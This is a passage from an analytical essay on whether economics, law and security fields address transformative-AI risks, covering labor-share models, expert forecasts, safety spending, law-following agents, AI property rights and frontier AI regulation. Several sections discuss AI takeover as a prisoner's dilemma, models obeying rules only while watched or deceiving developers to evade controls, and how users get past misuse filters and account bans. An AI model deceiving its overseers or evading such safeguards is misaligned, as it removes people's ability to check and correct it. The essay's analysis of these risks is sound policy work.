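where Q is the economy's total compute, H is the compute needed to replicate everybody's work, and A is what one unit of compute can produce. Each worker earns A times the compute it would take to replace him. Labor's share of income is H ÷ (Q + H), which tends to zero as Q grows. People who do supplementary work cannot escape this by charging more, because employers would automate the work as soon as it cost more than the compute.

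Suppose an economy has 100 workers, and one unit of compute can do the work of one worker. With 100 units of compute, workers receive half of all income. With 9,900 units, each worker still earns the same wage, but workers receive only 1% of all income because the rest of the economy has kept growing.

This need not happen quickly. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, and the amount needed to replicate a person at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. For 8 billion people, H is then at least 8 × 10²⁴, so compute would have to grow at least 8,000-fold before it matched human work and labor's share fell to a half. If compute doubles every year, that would take 13 years on the lower estimate and 23 years on the higher one. These figures are rough, and AGI would have to exist by then. But Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could reach 10⁵⁴ in the long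 run, which would reduce labor's share to practically nothing.

In this model, wages don't fall as computing gets cheaper. If better algorithms halve the compute that every task needs, a worker saves half as much compute as before, but each unit of compute produces twice as much, so his wage buys the same amount of goods.

Restrepo goes further and argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they could still make as much as they used to. If markets are efficient, this move can't increase total output, so the group must have been producing at least that much in the AGI economy, and competitive employers would have been paying them for it.

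This argument applies only to workers as a group, so some could still lose a great deal. It also assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the AGI economy bids up the price of land and energy, people in the zone might not be able to afford to farm. Restrepo accepts that the proof fails in that case, although he expects AGI to expand the supply of such resources. He shows that wages and the returns to land together would still rise, but someone who owns no land could still be worse off. The argument also assumes that people can keep their property and go on trading, which they could not count on after an AI takeover.

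Wages during the transition also depend on what limits automation. If compute is the limit, automation is gradual and total wages rise throughout. If algorithms are the limit, each breakthrough automates a task at once and some wages drop suddenly, while people whose tasks are still hard to automate temporarily earn large premiums. Restrepo says that how workers can share these risks is a central policy question.

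In *Discussion*, the formal response to Restrepo's paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) praised him for defining AGI in economic terms, which makes a rigorous discussion possible. The effect on wages is still uncertain. In Korinek and Suh's forecast and in GATE, wages collapse, whereas in Restrepo's model total wages hold up unless other resources are scarce. Governments would need to respond differently to these outcomes. If wages hold up while labor's share of income vanishes, the problem is extreme inequality, with most income going to the owners of compute. If wages collapse, people who own nothing may be unable to buy food. A handful of models cannot settle which outcome is more likely, so more work on the question could be very valuable.

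### What happened when economists had to assume transformative AI

Restrepo wrote his paper for a conference that is a natural test of whether economists can do this kind of work. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a large American network of research economists, held its *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop, Fall 2025* at Stanford on September 18 and 19. The organizers told authors to suspend disbelief, assume that something like Amodei's "country of geniuses" in a data center exists, and work out what it would mean for their specialty. *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, by Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, describes the sixteen chapters that came out of the workshop.

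Many of the chapters are clearly about AI more capable than today's. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb model "genius on demand", distinguishing workers who apply existing knowledge from those who create new knowledge. They find that AI may displace the routine workers entirely while pushing human geniuses toward more novel problems. Firms would underuse this AI at first, because managers have designed most workflows so that nobody needs to solve an unusual problem. Benjamin Jones finds that even with unlimited intelligence, research would still depend on physical experiments, regulatory approval and people willing to adopt the results. He concludes that being able to do a broad range of research tasks matters more than being superhuman at a few.

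Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reconsider Friedrich Hayek's argument that markets outperform central planning because knowledge is scattered among millions of people. If AI can extract and process that local knowledge, planning might become more efficient than markets. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet worry that AI that passes on information perfectly would leave people with less reason to produce any, and the supply could collapse. Stevenson asks where people would find meaning without work, and compares their situation to that of women after machines took over much of the housework. Korinek and Lockwood consider how to redesign public finance, which is urgent if Restrepo is right, because a government can't fund itself by taxing labor income when labor receives almost none of the income. Other chapters cover markets for AI agents and the concentration of AI providers.

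Some chapters stay closer to the present. Manning and Aguirre combine measures of American workers' exposure to AI and their ability to adapt to losing a job. They find that many of the most exposed workers are well placed to adapt, but 7.2 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, are highly exposed and poorly placed to adapt. These findings would help a government decide whom to support during a partial disruption, but they would become less useful as AI took over the jobs the adaptable workers had moved to. Coyle and Poquiz show how GDP misses free digital goods and improvements in quality, a problem that already exists and would grow.

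The NBER's previous volume on AI, published in 2019, focused primarily on systems that did specific tasks, according to Agrawal and colleagues. Encouragingly, six years later economists could write about AGI for a prestigious publisher, using the ordinary tools of their field. Their skills apparently carried over fairly well even where their earlier results did not. But the organizers had to tell them to assume transformative AI, and an author who wrote one chapter on that assumption may have then returned to a different subject. The NBER's rules also forbid policy recommendations, so the volume offers frameworks for policy instead.

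The same three editors, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), list nine "Grand Challenges" in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*. Three are standard subjects in economics: growth, innovation and who receives the income. The other six are who gets to make decisions, how AI changes economic rivalry between countries, what happens to the supply of information, how to keep AI safe, whether people's lives would go well, and how the transition would unfold. The agenda includes power concentration and safety, so the editors regard those risks as part of economists' work. But it is still a list of questions, of the kind people publish when a field is new.

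### What do economists expect?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* gives the best evidence of what economists believe when nobody tells them what to assume. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the institute and its coauthors surveyed 69 economists, 52 experts from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 "superforecasters" with excellent forecasting records, and 401 members of the public. The economists included specialists in AI or technological change and well-known figures such as Nobel laureates. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for differences in who responded.

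Respondents gave probabilities for how far AI would advance by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI can run semi-autonomous laboratories and complete coding tasks that would take a person five days, and robots can do basic jobs around the home. In the rapid scenario, AI can run a business as well as a highly competent chief executive, and robots can do nearly all household and industrial tasks faster than people. Economists gave the moderate scenario a 47% chance and the rapid one 14%. Their total of 61% was close to the AI experts' 62%, so the two groups had similar expectations about the technology.

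Yet the economists expected the economy to stay close to past trends, growing about 2.5% a year. When the researchers asked them to assume the rapid scenario, the median forecast rose to only 3.5%, a rate the United States last averaged over the ten years from 1992 to 2001. The extra percentage point would make the economy 25% larger by 2050. In this scenario, they expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62.6% to 55% by 2050, and attributed about half of the fall, or 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth, a level last seen in 1939.

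The respondents gave several reasons for expecting so little growth. Electricity, cars and personal computers raised productivity only decades after they came into wide use. Power plants, data centers and robot factories take years to build. Some respondents thought that an aging population, trade wars and political instability would offset some of the benefit, and others pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained growth above 10%. A few mentioned war, social collapse or extinction.

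Cunningham, in *Taking AGI Literally*, finds the forecasts hard to reconcile with standard economic models. He defines AGI as AI that can do every task any person can, using robots for the physical ones, and treats it as more labor. He starts with 100 million AI workers, roughly his estimate of what the world's chips could support in 2030, and doubles their number every year. If they all work in the United States, its effective labor force soon doubles every year too. Under his assumption that labor receives two-thirds of income, this alone would multiply output by 2^(2/3), or about 1.59, each year. Cunningham says GDP would rise by a third, which is too low. As capital catches up, output also starts to double every year, until land, energy or minerals run short.

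He answers the objection about slow adoption with a calculation in which potential output doubles every year, but the economy closes only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, a half-life of about 20 years. Actual output grows by 3.5% in the first year, 10% in the second and 21% in the third. By the end of the fifth year, it is nearly three times its starting level. Growth in the first year would look almost normal, and a forecast based on it would greatly underestimate growth in the fifth.

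The survey's forecasts for 2030 are therefore easier to defend than those for 2050, because even if AI reached the rapid scenario in 2030, its economic effects might barely have begun. It is much harder to see why growth would average only 3.5% over the following two decades. Some economists told Cunningham's side of the debate that AI might either raise or lower GDP, and that their modest forecasts average the two possibilities. He replies that their ranges should then be much wider, yet even the low end of their forecasts is higher in the rapid scenario than in their overall forecast. Their 80% range for growth in 2050 was 1% to 7%, far below the 100% growth of an economy that doubles every year.

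A better defense is that something other than labor will hold the economy back. Cunningham argues that if human workers are still a bottleneck, AI can't yet do everything they can, so it isn't AGI. That is fair by his definition, but experiments that take years, energy shortages and slow regulators would remain obstacles however many AI workers there were. He accepts that fixed resources must eventually limit growth, and thinks the incentive to get around regulation would be enormous. The disagreement is then about how soon these limits would slow growth, which is the sort of question economists know how to study.

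The same survey suggests that economists' policy ideas come mostly from earlier waves of automation. The most popular policy, favored by 72% of economists, was retraining people who leave jobs at high risk of automation. They expected it to bring about 2.76 million people back into the workforce in the rapid scenario, or one percentage point. But retraining a displaced clerk as a nurse makes much less sense if a robot can do the nursing faster and more reliably. Only 37% of economists supported a universal basic income, compared with 48% of the public, and just 14% supported a job guarantee, compared with 57%. Economists may well be right that these policies would work badly. But retraining would not be enough if most people could no longer earn a living, and the survey gives little sign that economists agree on anything else.

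### How many economists are doing the work?

Some AI safety researchers think economists' training gives them a blind spot. Economics divides inputs into labor and capital, and counts machines as capital. AGI would be manufactured like a machine but could learn new jobs and start companies like a person, so the usual intuitions about either category may mislead. Critics also say economists expect markets to settle into an equilibrium, treat GDP as a measure of how much the world has changed, and assume that everyone will prefer trade to theft.

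The complaint about equilibrium is the weakest of these. As defenders of the economists point out, a market can balance supply and demand at every moment while both grow very fast. Restrepo assumes competitive equilibrium throughout and still finds that labor's share tends to zero. Cunningham changes a textbook model only by counting AGI as labor, and output then doubles every year. Economists who use the standard tools reach startling conclusions once they accept the premise, so the profession's reluctance to accept it matters more than any defect in the tools. Other fields share this reluctance.

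The point about trade and theft is stronger. A system far more capable than us might do better by taking our resources than by buying them, and standard models leave this possibility out. Economists can use these models to estimate what people would earn if AI respected property rights, so the models are more useful for studying labor displacement than takeover.

In April 2026 one critic said that fewer than a dozen economists take transformative AI seriously. Others replied that this number was far too low, though one of them agreed that the subject was still a niche. The NBER volume alone has about thirty authors. But some of them wrote about transformative AI because the organizers asked them to, and very few economists have studied it as long as Korinek, who says in *The economics of transformative AI* that he has worked on the subject for nearly a decade.

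The highest available count is the more than 200 people, including sixteen Nobel laureates, who signed a statement announced on July 13, 2026 in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). Brynjolfsson, Agrawal, Korinek and Cunningham organized the statement, which says that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It calls for more research on AI's economic effects and for new policies and institutions to prepare for them. It seems unlikely that so many eminent economists would have signed it a few years earlier, and the statement should make the subject more respectable for younger colleagues who worry about their careers.

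However, signing a statement takes a few minutes, so a signature doesn't show that someone studies the subject. The 200 signatories include AI researchers as well as economists, and they don't all expect the same future. Acemoglu welcomed the statement as a call to redirect AI for the benefit of workers, which he could want even if his forecast of 0.06% a year is right. Brynjolfsson said that AI's capabilities are advancing far faster than economists' understanding of their implications, which suggests that the profession hasn't studied the problem enough.

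The result of the w/E rule depends heavily on how many economists we count. If the alignment field has 1,000 people and a dozen economists work full-time on transformative AI, a newcomer who could do either kind of work equally well should choose alignment only if it has more than 83 times the weight of labor displacement. With 30 economists, the threshold is 33 times, and with 200 it is 5 times. The rule is unreliable for such small fields, as we saw, and most of the 200 surely work on other things most of the time. Somebody who thinks that AI takeover would kill everyone and that mass unemployment would be survivable might reasonably give takeover several times the weight, but justifying 83 times takes a more extreme view.

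The larger profession could still change this result if enough of its ordinary work also applies to transformative AI. In the earlier illustration with 50,000 people in the adjacent field, 1% of their effort would equal the work of 500 full-time researchers. Adoption studies and hiring data might add up to that much, since they would help a government see the transition coming. But they would help least with questions about wages and income after AI can do nearly everything, so a newcomer should count work on the next few years separately from work on transformative AI. Counted this way, a fair number of economists seem to work on near-term labor displacement, but very few on displacement by transformative AI.

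Established economists who changed topic could help fill that gap. In *Economists, mobilize*, joelbkr urges economists to treat AI with the urgency they gave to COVID, when many dropped other projects to write about the pandemic. He concedes that some of those papers weren't very good, but he thinks the urgency has to come first. He expects many economists to say they have little to contribute. The NBER conference suggests that they are wrong, since authors from fields as different as public finance and the theory of the firm found something to write about.

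### Jones on what to spend on AI safety

At least one economist has also studied existential risk from AI, alignment's own subject. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones of Stanford treats extinction as an ordinary problem in cost-benefit analysis. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in its response to COVID, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. American agencies value a life at about $10 million in safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income every year could be worthwhile, provided that the money reduces the risk.

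Jones's model makes this more precise. If s is the share of income to spend on reducing the risk, the best choice satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption, and $10 million is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With deliberately low figures of 0.01 for effectiveness and 1% for the risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, so society should spend about 1.8% of its income.

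His main calculation lets effectiveness fall as spending rises. He assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, and that money could eliminate at most half of it, with an entire year's GDP eliminating a quarter. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the initial risk is only 0.5%. Many arguments for preventing extinction rest on the trillions of people who might live later, but these results don't depend on valuing future generations, only on people's ordinary interest in staying alive.

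These numbers depend heavily on his assumptions, which he varied in 10 million simulations. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount to spend averaged slightly above 8% of GDP, but was zero in about a third of the simulations, because the risk was negligible or the money would have done too little. Jones still thinks that spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, is justified. That is over 300 times the $1 billion or so that 80,000 Hours estimates the world spends on alignment and control. Part of Jones's sum would presumably go to other work, since he also counts the risk that somebody uses AI to design a deadly virus.

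The estimate weakens premise 2 only slightly, because Jones doesn't explain how to align an AI system. He does give governments a reason to pay for the work, in terms that finance ministries already use for road safety and air pollution. But he had to guess how much spending can reduce the risk, and how quickly. Economists have no special way of finding this out. If alignment researchers could narrow the range of plausible answers, they would help decide whether the right budget is closer to zero or to 20% of GDP.

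## Do law and public policy prepare for transformative AI?

Most lawyers who work on AI, like most economists, deal with the systems people use now. They argue about whether a company may train a model on copyrighted books, what personal data it may collect, whether a hiring program discriminates against older applicants, and who pays when a chatbot gives harmful advice. Legislators have similar interests. The law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which lists bills in Congress, includes the SAFE Bet Act, a sports gambling bill, among its restrictions on developers. It also lists a bill that would make federal officials disclose AI-generated content in their publications, and another against using AI to impersonate people for fraud.

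Some of this work would carry over to transformative AI much better than other parts. Privacy rules might matter more, because AI could read everything that a government or company records about us, which no human staff has time to do. Rules on who is responsible for an AI agent's mistakes would also be useful, since there would be many more agents. But a ban on discrimination in hiring protects people only while employers still hire people, and a right to have a human review an automated decision may help little if the reviewer understands the case less well than the AI did. A single θ for the whole legal profession would hide these differences.

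### Agents that refuse illegal orders

A few legal scholars consider much more capable AI. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is about agents that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. People already use computers to commit crimes, and such an agent could do so for its user. A human employee may refuse an illegal order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an agent that simply does what it is told has neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore argue that companies should design agents to refuse illegal actions even when the user insists.

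The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest when the user is a government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, say it is essential to verify that agents will obey the law before entrusting them with government power. Officials can restrain a leader by refusing unlawful orders, and replacing those officials with obedient software would remove that restraint.

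An AI agent cannot currently break the law, because legal duties fall on persons. O'Keefe writes in the Institute for Law & AI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* that telling AIs to follow the law is currently a bit like telling cows to. His group proposes giving agents legal duties without making them legal persons, so that an agent could violate a law without having a person's full rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, looks for existing legal analogues, including one in Spain, and examines whether engineers could build such agents.

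That technical question is the main objection to the proposal. Nobody can yet guarantee that a capable model will follow any given rule, and a model might obey the law while testers are watching and break it later. Making an agent law-abiding is therefore an alignment problem, and lawyers can solve only part of it, by saying which laws should apply and how to interpret them.

A commenter on *Law-Following AI 1*, the forum post that introduced an early version of the idea, objected that if we could give an AI any rules we liked, we could have it do what people want, and it would then follow the good laws anyway. The reply was that most people would rather live among agents that scrupulously follow the law than among agents that ignore it, and that the AI need only follow some defined set of laws. The reply seems right for agents that serve one person. An agent perfectly aligned with a criminal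 would help him commit crimes, so law-following adds a protection against misuse that alignment with the user doesn't provide, though it adds much less if the user can also change the law.

### Property and contracts for AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask what the law could do about AIs whose goals already conflict with ours. They model humans and AIs as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace. The payoffs below are made up, with the humans' listed first.

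| | AIs leave humans alone | AIs attack |
|---|---|---|
| Humans leave AIs alone | 50, 50 | 0, 70 |
| Humans attack | 70, 0 | 20, 20 |

If the AIs are peaceful, humans get 70 by attacking (perhaps by shutting them all down) and 50 by leaving them alone. If the AIs attack, humans get 20 by fighting back and 0 otherwise. Attacking is better in both cases, and the AIs face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 20 each.

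Salib and Goldstein think that giving AIs a right not to be needlessly harmed, as some animals have, would do little. In the example, humans would still gain 20 by violating it. *Beyond Control*, a forum post explaining the argument, similarly argues that mere promises of peace could collapse if the balance of power changed slightly.

They would instead give AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm done to them. Corporations already have these rights. Without them, a person could accept an AI's work and refuse to pay, so the AI would have little reason to offer it. The two sides could use these rights to make many small deals, each of which risks little, and both would then have more to lose from a war. In a summary for Lawfare, a site on law and national security, they compare this to how trade reduces the risk of conflict between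 countries.

Suppose trade brings each side 2 a year during peace. If both discount future gains at 5% a year, the trade is worth 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40, which raises the value of peace to 90. Neither side would then give up peace for the 70 it could get from a surprise attack. But each would still prefer to attack if it expected the other to do so, because it would get 20 by attacking and nothing by holding back. Trade therefore makes peace stable if both sides trust it to last, but doesn't ensure that they will trust it.

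The main objection is that AIs may not need us for long. If they expect human work to lose its value soon, they might in effect discount the gains from trade at 20% a year. The trade is then worth only 10, peace is worth 60, and attacking is again the better choice, as it is in this example at any rate above 10%. An AI that becomes more powerful may also expect to win a war with fewer losses, which raises the payoff from attacking. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and identify many ways a catastrophic conflict could still start. They see the rights as a foundation for further laws that would impose duties on AIs directly.

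If Restrepo is right that nearly all income will eventually go to the owners of computing power, the right to own property might also let AIs come to own much of the economy without attacking anyone. Still, this legal work addresses the risk that specialists say nobody else studies, and it could help even if alignment fails.

### What is already law?

The proposals in these articles are far from becoming law, but legislators have also begun to write rules for AI more capable than today's. The table gives the status of the main measures in early December 2026.

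| Measure | Status | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law | Includes a duty to report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Law | Large developers publish safety plans |
| US Executive Order 14409 | In force, but voluntary for companies | Government review of frontier models |
| September 2026 accord | Voluntary pledge by six companies | Internal controls, outside audits and board oversight |
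| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Independent evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval required before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies, safety standards and limits on capability growth |
| Anthropic's proposal | Leaked draft | A judge can block a release at the government's request |

The state laws came after a fight over SB 1047, an earlier California bill. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), states responded partly by emphasizing liability less and transparency more. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce risks and how they keep their models secure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks of this kind.

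The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows how much the coverage of state AI laws depends on their definitions. These laws count a model using deception to evade its developer's controls, an early sign of takeover, as a critical safety incident. But their definition of catastrophic risk covers only death, injury or property damage from a single incident, so it would not include AI pushing most people out of work over ten years.

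Europe's law can miss incidents for a different reason. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The part of the Act that seemed most likely to apply requires companies to report serious harm to property, which appears to mean physical objects. Since nothing physical broke, there might have been no duty to report the incident. The European Commission has recognized the mismatch, and its guidelines offer a workaround for cybersecurity incidents.

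The federal proposals go much further. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. MONITOR would create a full licensing system, while FRONTIER is the least prescriptive. Both rely on independent organizations to verify that models are safe.

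Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest proposal. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before anyone used them, even internally, and would make developers liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, require companies to limit growth in their models' capabilities or in the inputs used to develop them. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", in effect allowing it to ban fully automated AI research. According to a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the government could also fine violators and use emergency powers against models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

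These provisions contradict the claim in *AI regulation is unsafe* that no government would consider regulating misaligned AI, but Congress may not pass them. SAFE has only one Republican backer, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay in November 2026 warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. The essay doesn't bind companies, but it suggests that the idea of AI takeover has reached people close to power in Beijing. China's economic planning agency said the same month that the country would speed up AI legislation.

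### Licensing without a licensing law

While Congress was debating, the Trump administration began to decide which models companies could release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes how this happened. On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order that called for a voluntary framework and expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. At the government's request, OpenAI limited its June 26 release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On July 8, Axios reported that the government had approved a broad launch.

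The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but has not published it. In Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) says it is unclear which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that some testing details should be secret, but suggests a public threshold for computing power or capability so that developers at least know whether the government is reviewing them.

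Lawyers had said that a president could not do this by order alone. Just Security, a legal forum, explained that mandatory licensing would need statutory authority and that courts would quickly block an attempt without it. That may well be correct, but a company that has just watched a competitor lose access to its market may comply without going to court. The episode is weak evidence that the law is ready for transformative AI. It does show that the executive branch can act within days when it considers a model dangerous, but acting this way also lets officials favor companies they like.

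The companies have also made promises. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement from September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have now agreed to form safety-monitoring teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, with no stated deadline for the auditors to finish. The companies are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later.

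### Which rules would still work?

Critics complain that other fields mostly deal with today's AI. SAFE, as written, is a clear exception, because its limits on capability growth and automated research would make little sense for ordinary software. But a rule about transformative AI can still rely on institutions that are too slow to keep up with it.

Hashim and colleagues consider time SAFE's biggest problem. The emergency powers would start almost at once, but most other measures would take 18 months. At the pace MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, 18 months would bring as much change as 15 years do now, so the officials who wrote the first standards would be regulating technology they had never seen.

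The government also needs enough evaluators. One blueprint would make developers pass an assessment before releasing a model. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) says such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up with new models. It counts roughly five frontier developers, few enough that the government might test their models faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Suppose each developer releases six major models a year and each model takes ten evaluators a month to test. CAISI would need 25 full-time evaluators. If AI made development ten times as fast, CAISI would need 250 to test as thoroughly. Otherwise, it would have to let AI do much of the testing, and somebody would have to make sure the AI was trustworthy.

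Human oversight has the same problem. If 100 people can each check 50 decisions a day and a company's agents make a million, people can check only 0.5% of them. "Meaningful" oversight might have to mean approving a few important steps, such as starting to train a new model, instead of reviewing the agents' daily work. A rule that covered only those steps could still work when AI does most of the research.

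Under Anthropic's proposal, the Commerce Department could ask a judge to block a model that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Neely (2026) in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*. Neely likes having a test that a court can enforce, but warns that much will depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent". A model that might slowly learn to deceive its developers could be very dangerous without posing an imminent risk that anyone can prove. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thinks the draft is much weaker than FRONTIER and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

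Some scholars would instead exempt an AI regulator from the usual administrative procedures so it could keep up with the technology. That would help against takeover or misuse, but it would also remove protections against officials who abuse their power. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration secretly giving one political party early access to a new model before an election and refusing it to the other. The center wants disclosure, judicial review and possibly a power for Congress to override restrictions. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, adds that any licensing system should protect free speech, even though it is unclear whether model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are speech. All these safeguards take time, so a compromise would be to let the government stop a model immediately and require a court to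 review the decision soon afterward, since a wrongly delayed release is usually easier to correct than a wrongly permitted one.

Liability, by contrast, can influence a company before anything goes wrong. A developer that expects to pay for any damage it causes has a reason to test carefully, even if a trial would take years. But a company worth $1 trillion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, and after an AI takeover nobody could sue. The Institute for Security and Technology observes that the blueprint it examined contains a single principle on liability and leaves the working standard for later.

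The limits on capability growth would be the most durable provisions, because they slow the technology that every other rule has to keep up with. They could also give governments time to respond to unemployment. The other provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe concern dangerous models and don't address how people would live without wages. A perfectly safe AI that did everyone's job would pass every test in the three bills. This record therefore weakens premise 2, that almost nobody else works on takeover, more than it supports premise 1.

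### Who is doing the legal work?

The scholars who study advanced AI are also less separate from the AI safety movement than premise 1 suggests. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, both have positions at the Center for AI Safety and at Forethought. O'Keefe writes for the Institute for Law & AI, whose *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) describe a meeting of more than forty scholars from law, computer science and related disciplines. That is a respectable number for a new idea but a tiny one for a profession as large as law. O'Keefe and colleagues say law-following AI may be one of the most neglected and urgent topics in law.

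If forty people work full-time on law for transformative AI and 1,000 work on alignment, the w/E rule favors alignment only if it has more than 25 times the weight. Most of the forty surely do other work too, which would raise the threshold. In a broader count in 2025, an advocate in Washington found about 200 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States, which would lower the threshold to five times. But many of these researchers work on takeover, and the group overlaps with the 500 non-technical people in McAleese's count, so not all of them represent outside effort on the other risks.

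The same advocate complained that most of this research was too abstract to help anyone write a rule. He found only about 56 people who lobbied or campaigned for AI governance, fewer than one for every three researchers. In his view, a paper that sorts risks into categories can affect a company only if somebody uses it to think of a policy, somebody else drafts the policy, an advocate takes it to a legislator and the legislature passes it. With so few advocates, this process usually stops before a law is passed. He had met congressional staff who did not know that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers, and talking with them would have helped more than writing another paper.

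He ran an advocacy group that was short of money, so he had an interest in this conclusion, and he did not publish the list behind his count. Abstract work can also become useful when politicians suddenly want ideas, as they did in 2026. But the complaint fits what has happened with "pacing", which means deliberately controlling how fast AI advances. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support the tools for it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues then spent most of a week working out options for domestic regulation, which they described as tentative in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). In mid-November, Leicht wrote in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that no one knew what pacing meant or how to implement it, and that the work would eventually have to include bill text.

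Within weeks, the SAFE draft proposed letting CAISI limit the growth of capabilities. To use that power, CAISI would have to choose a measure of capability, decide how much growth is too much and detect any company that hides its best model. It could limit computing power instead, which is easier to measure, but better algorithms would let companies make progress within the limit. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are confident that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Lawyers can draft the duty to report and the penalty for cheating, but they need people who understand model training to tell them what to measure.

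## Do security specialists cover the misuse of powerful AI?

Misuse is the risk that other fields know best among those premise 1 assigns to them, and much of their work applies no matter where a criminal got his idea. If an AI finds a flaw in a hospital's software, the hospital can fix it with the same patch it would use if a human hacker had found it. But some of the defenses are inside the AI companies and are built mostly by machine-learning researchers, and no older field could take over that work.

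### Defenses outside and inside AI companies

The table gives a rough division of the work.

| Defense | Where | Who does it | Machine-learning skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Outside | Virologists, epidemiologists, health officials | Little |
| Software patching | Outside | Programmers, security engineers | Little |
| Policing | Outside | Detectives, prosecutors | Little |
| Intelligence | Outside | Regional and technical analysts | Some |
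| Refusal training | Inside | Machine-learning researchers | A lot |
| Misuse filters | Inside | Machine-learning researchers, advised by biologists and security experts | A lot |
| Account bans | Inside | Fraud and threat investigators | Some |
| Protection of model weights | Inside | Security engineers | Some |

Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. A misuse filter is a separate program that reads the conversation and blocks dangerous parts of it. Both are useless if somebody steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter and train it to stop refusing.

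These defenses work much better together. Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent. A user who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one request through. If the company bans him after five blocked attempts, his chance falls to about 5%. But if he can open 20 accounts, he gets 100 attempts again and his chance returns to 63%. Machine-learning researchers can improve the filter, but noticing that 20 accounts belong to one person is closer to the work of a bank's fraud department.

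The attempts may not be independent, since one trick can work on many requests. In February 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an automated technique that produces such tricks against even the best-defended systems. AISI has also worked with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on whether AI companies could adopt the security industry's system for reporting software flaws, so that outsiders who find a way around a safeguard tell the company first.

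The companies also rely on older security methods, and a bank's security engineer would recognize nearly all of OpenAI's. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025), OpenAI uses access controls, hardened infrastructure, monitoring, and "egress controls", which limit what can leave its network. It also planned a program for customers who work on cyberdefense.

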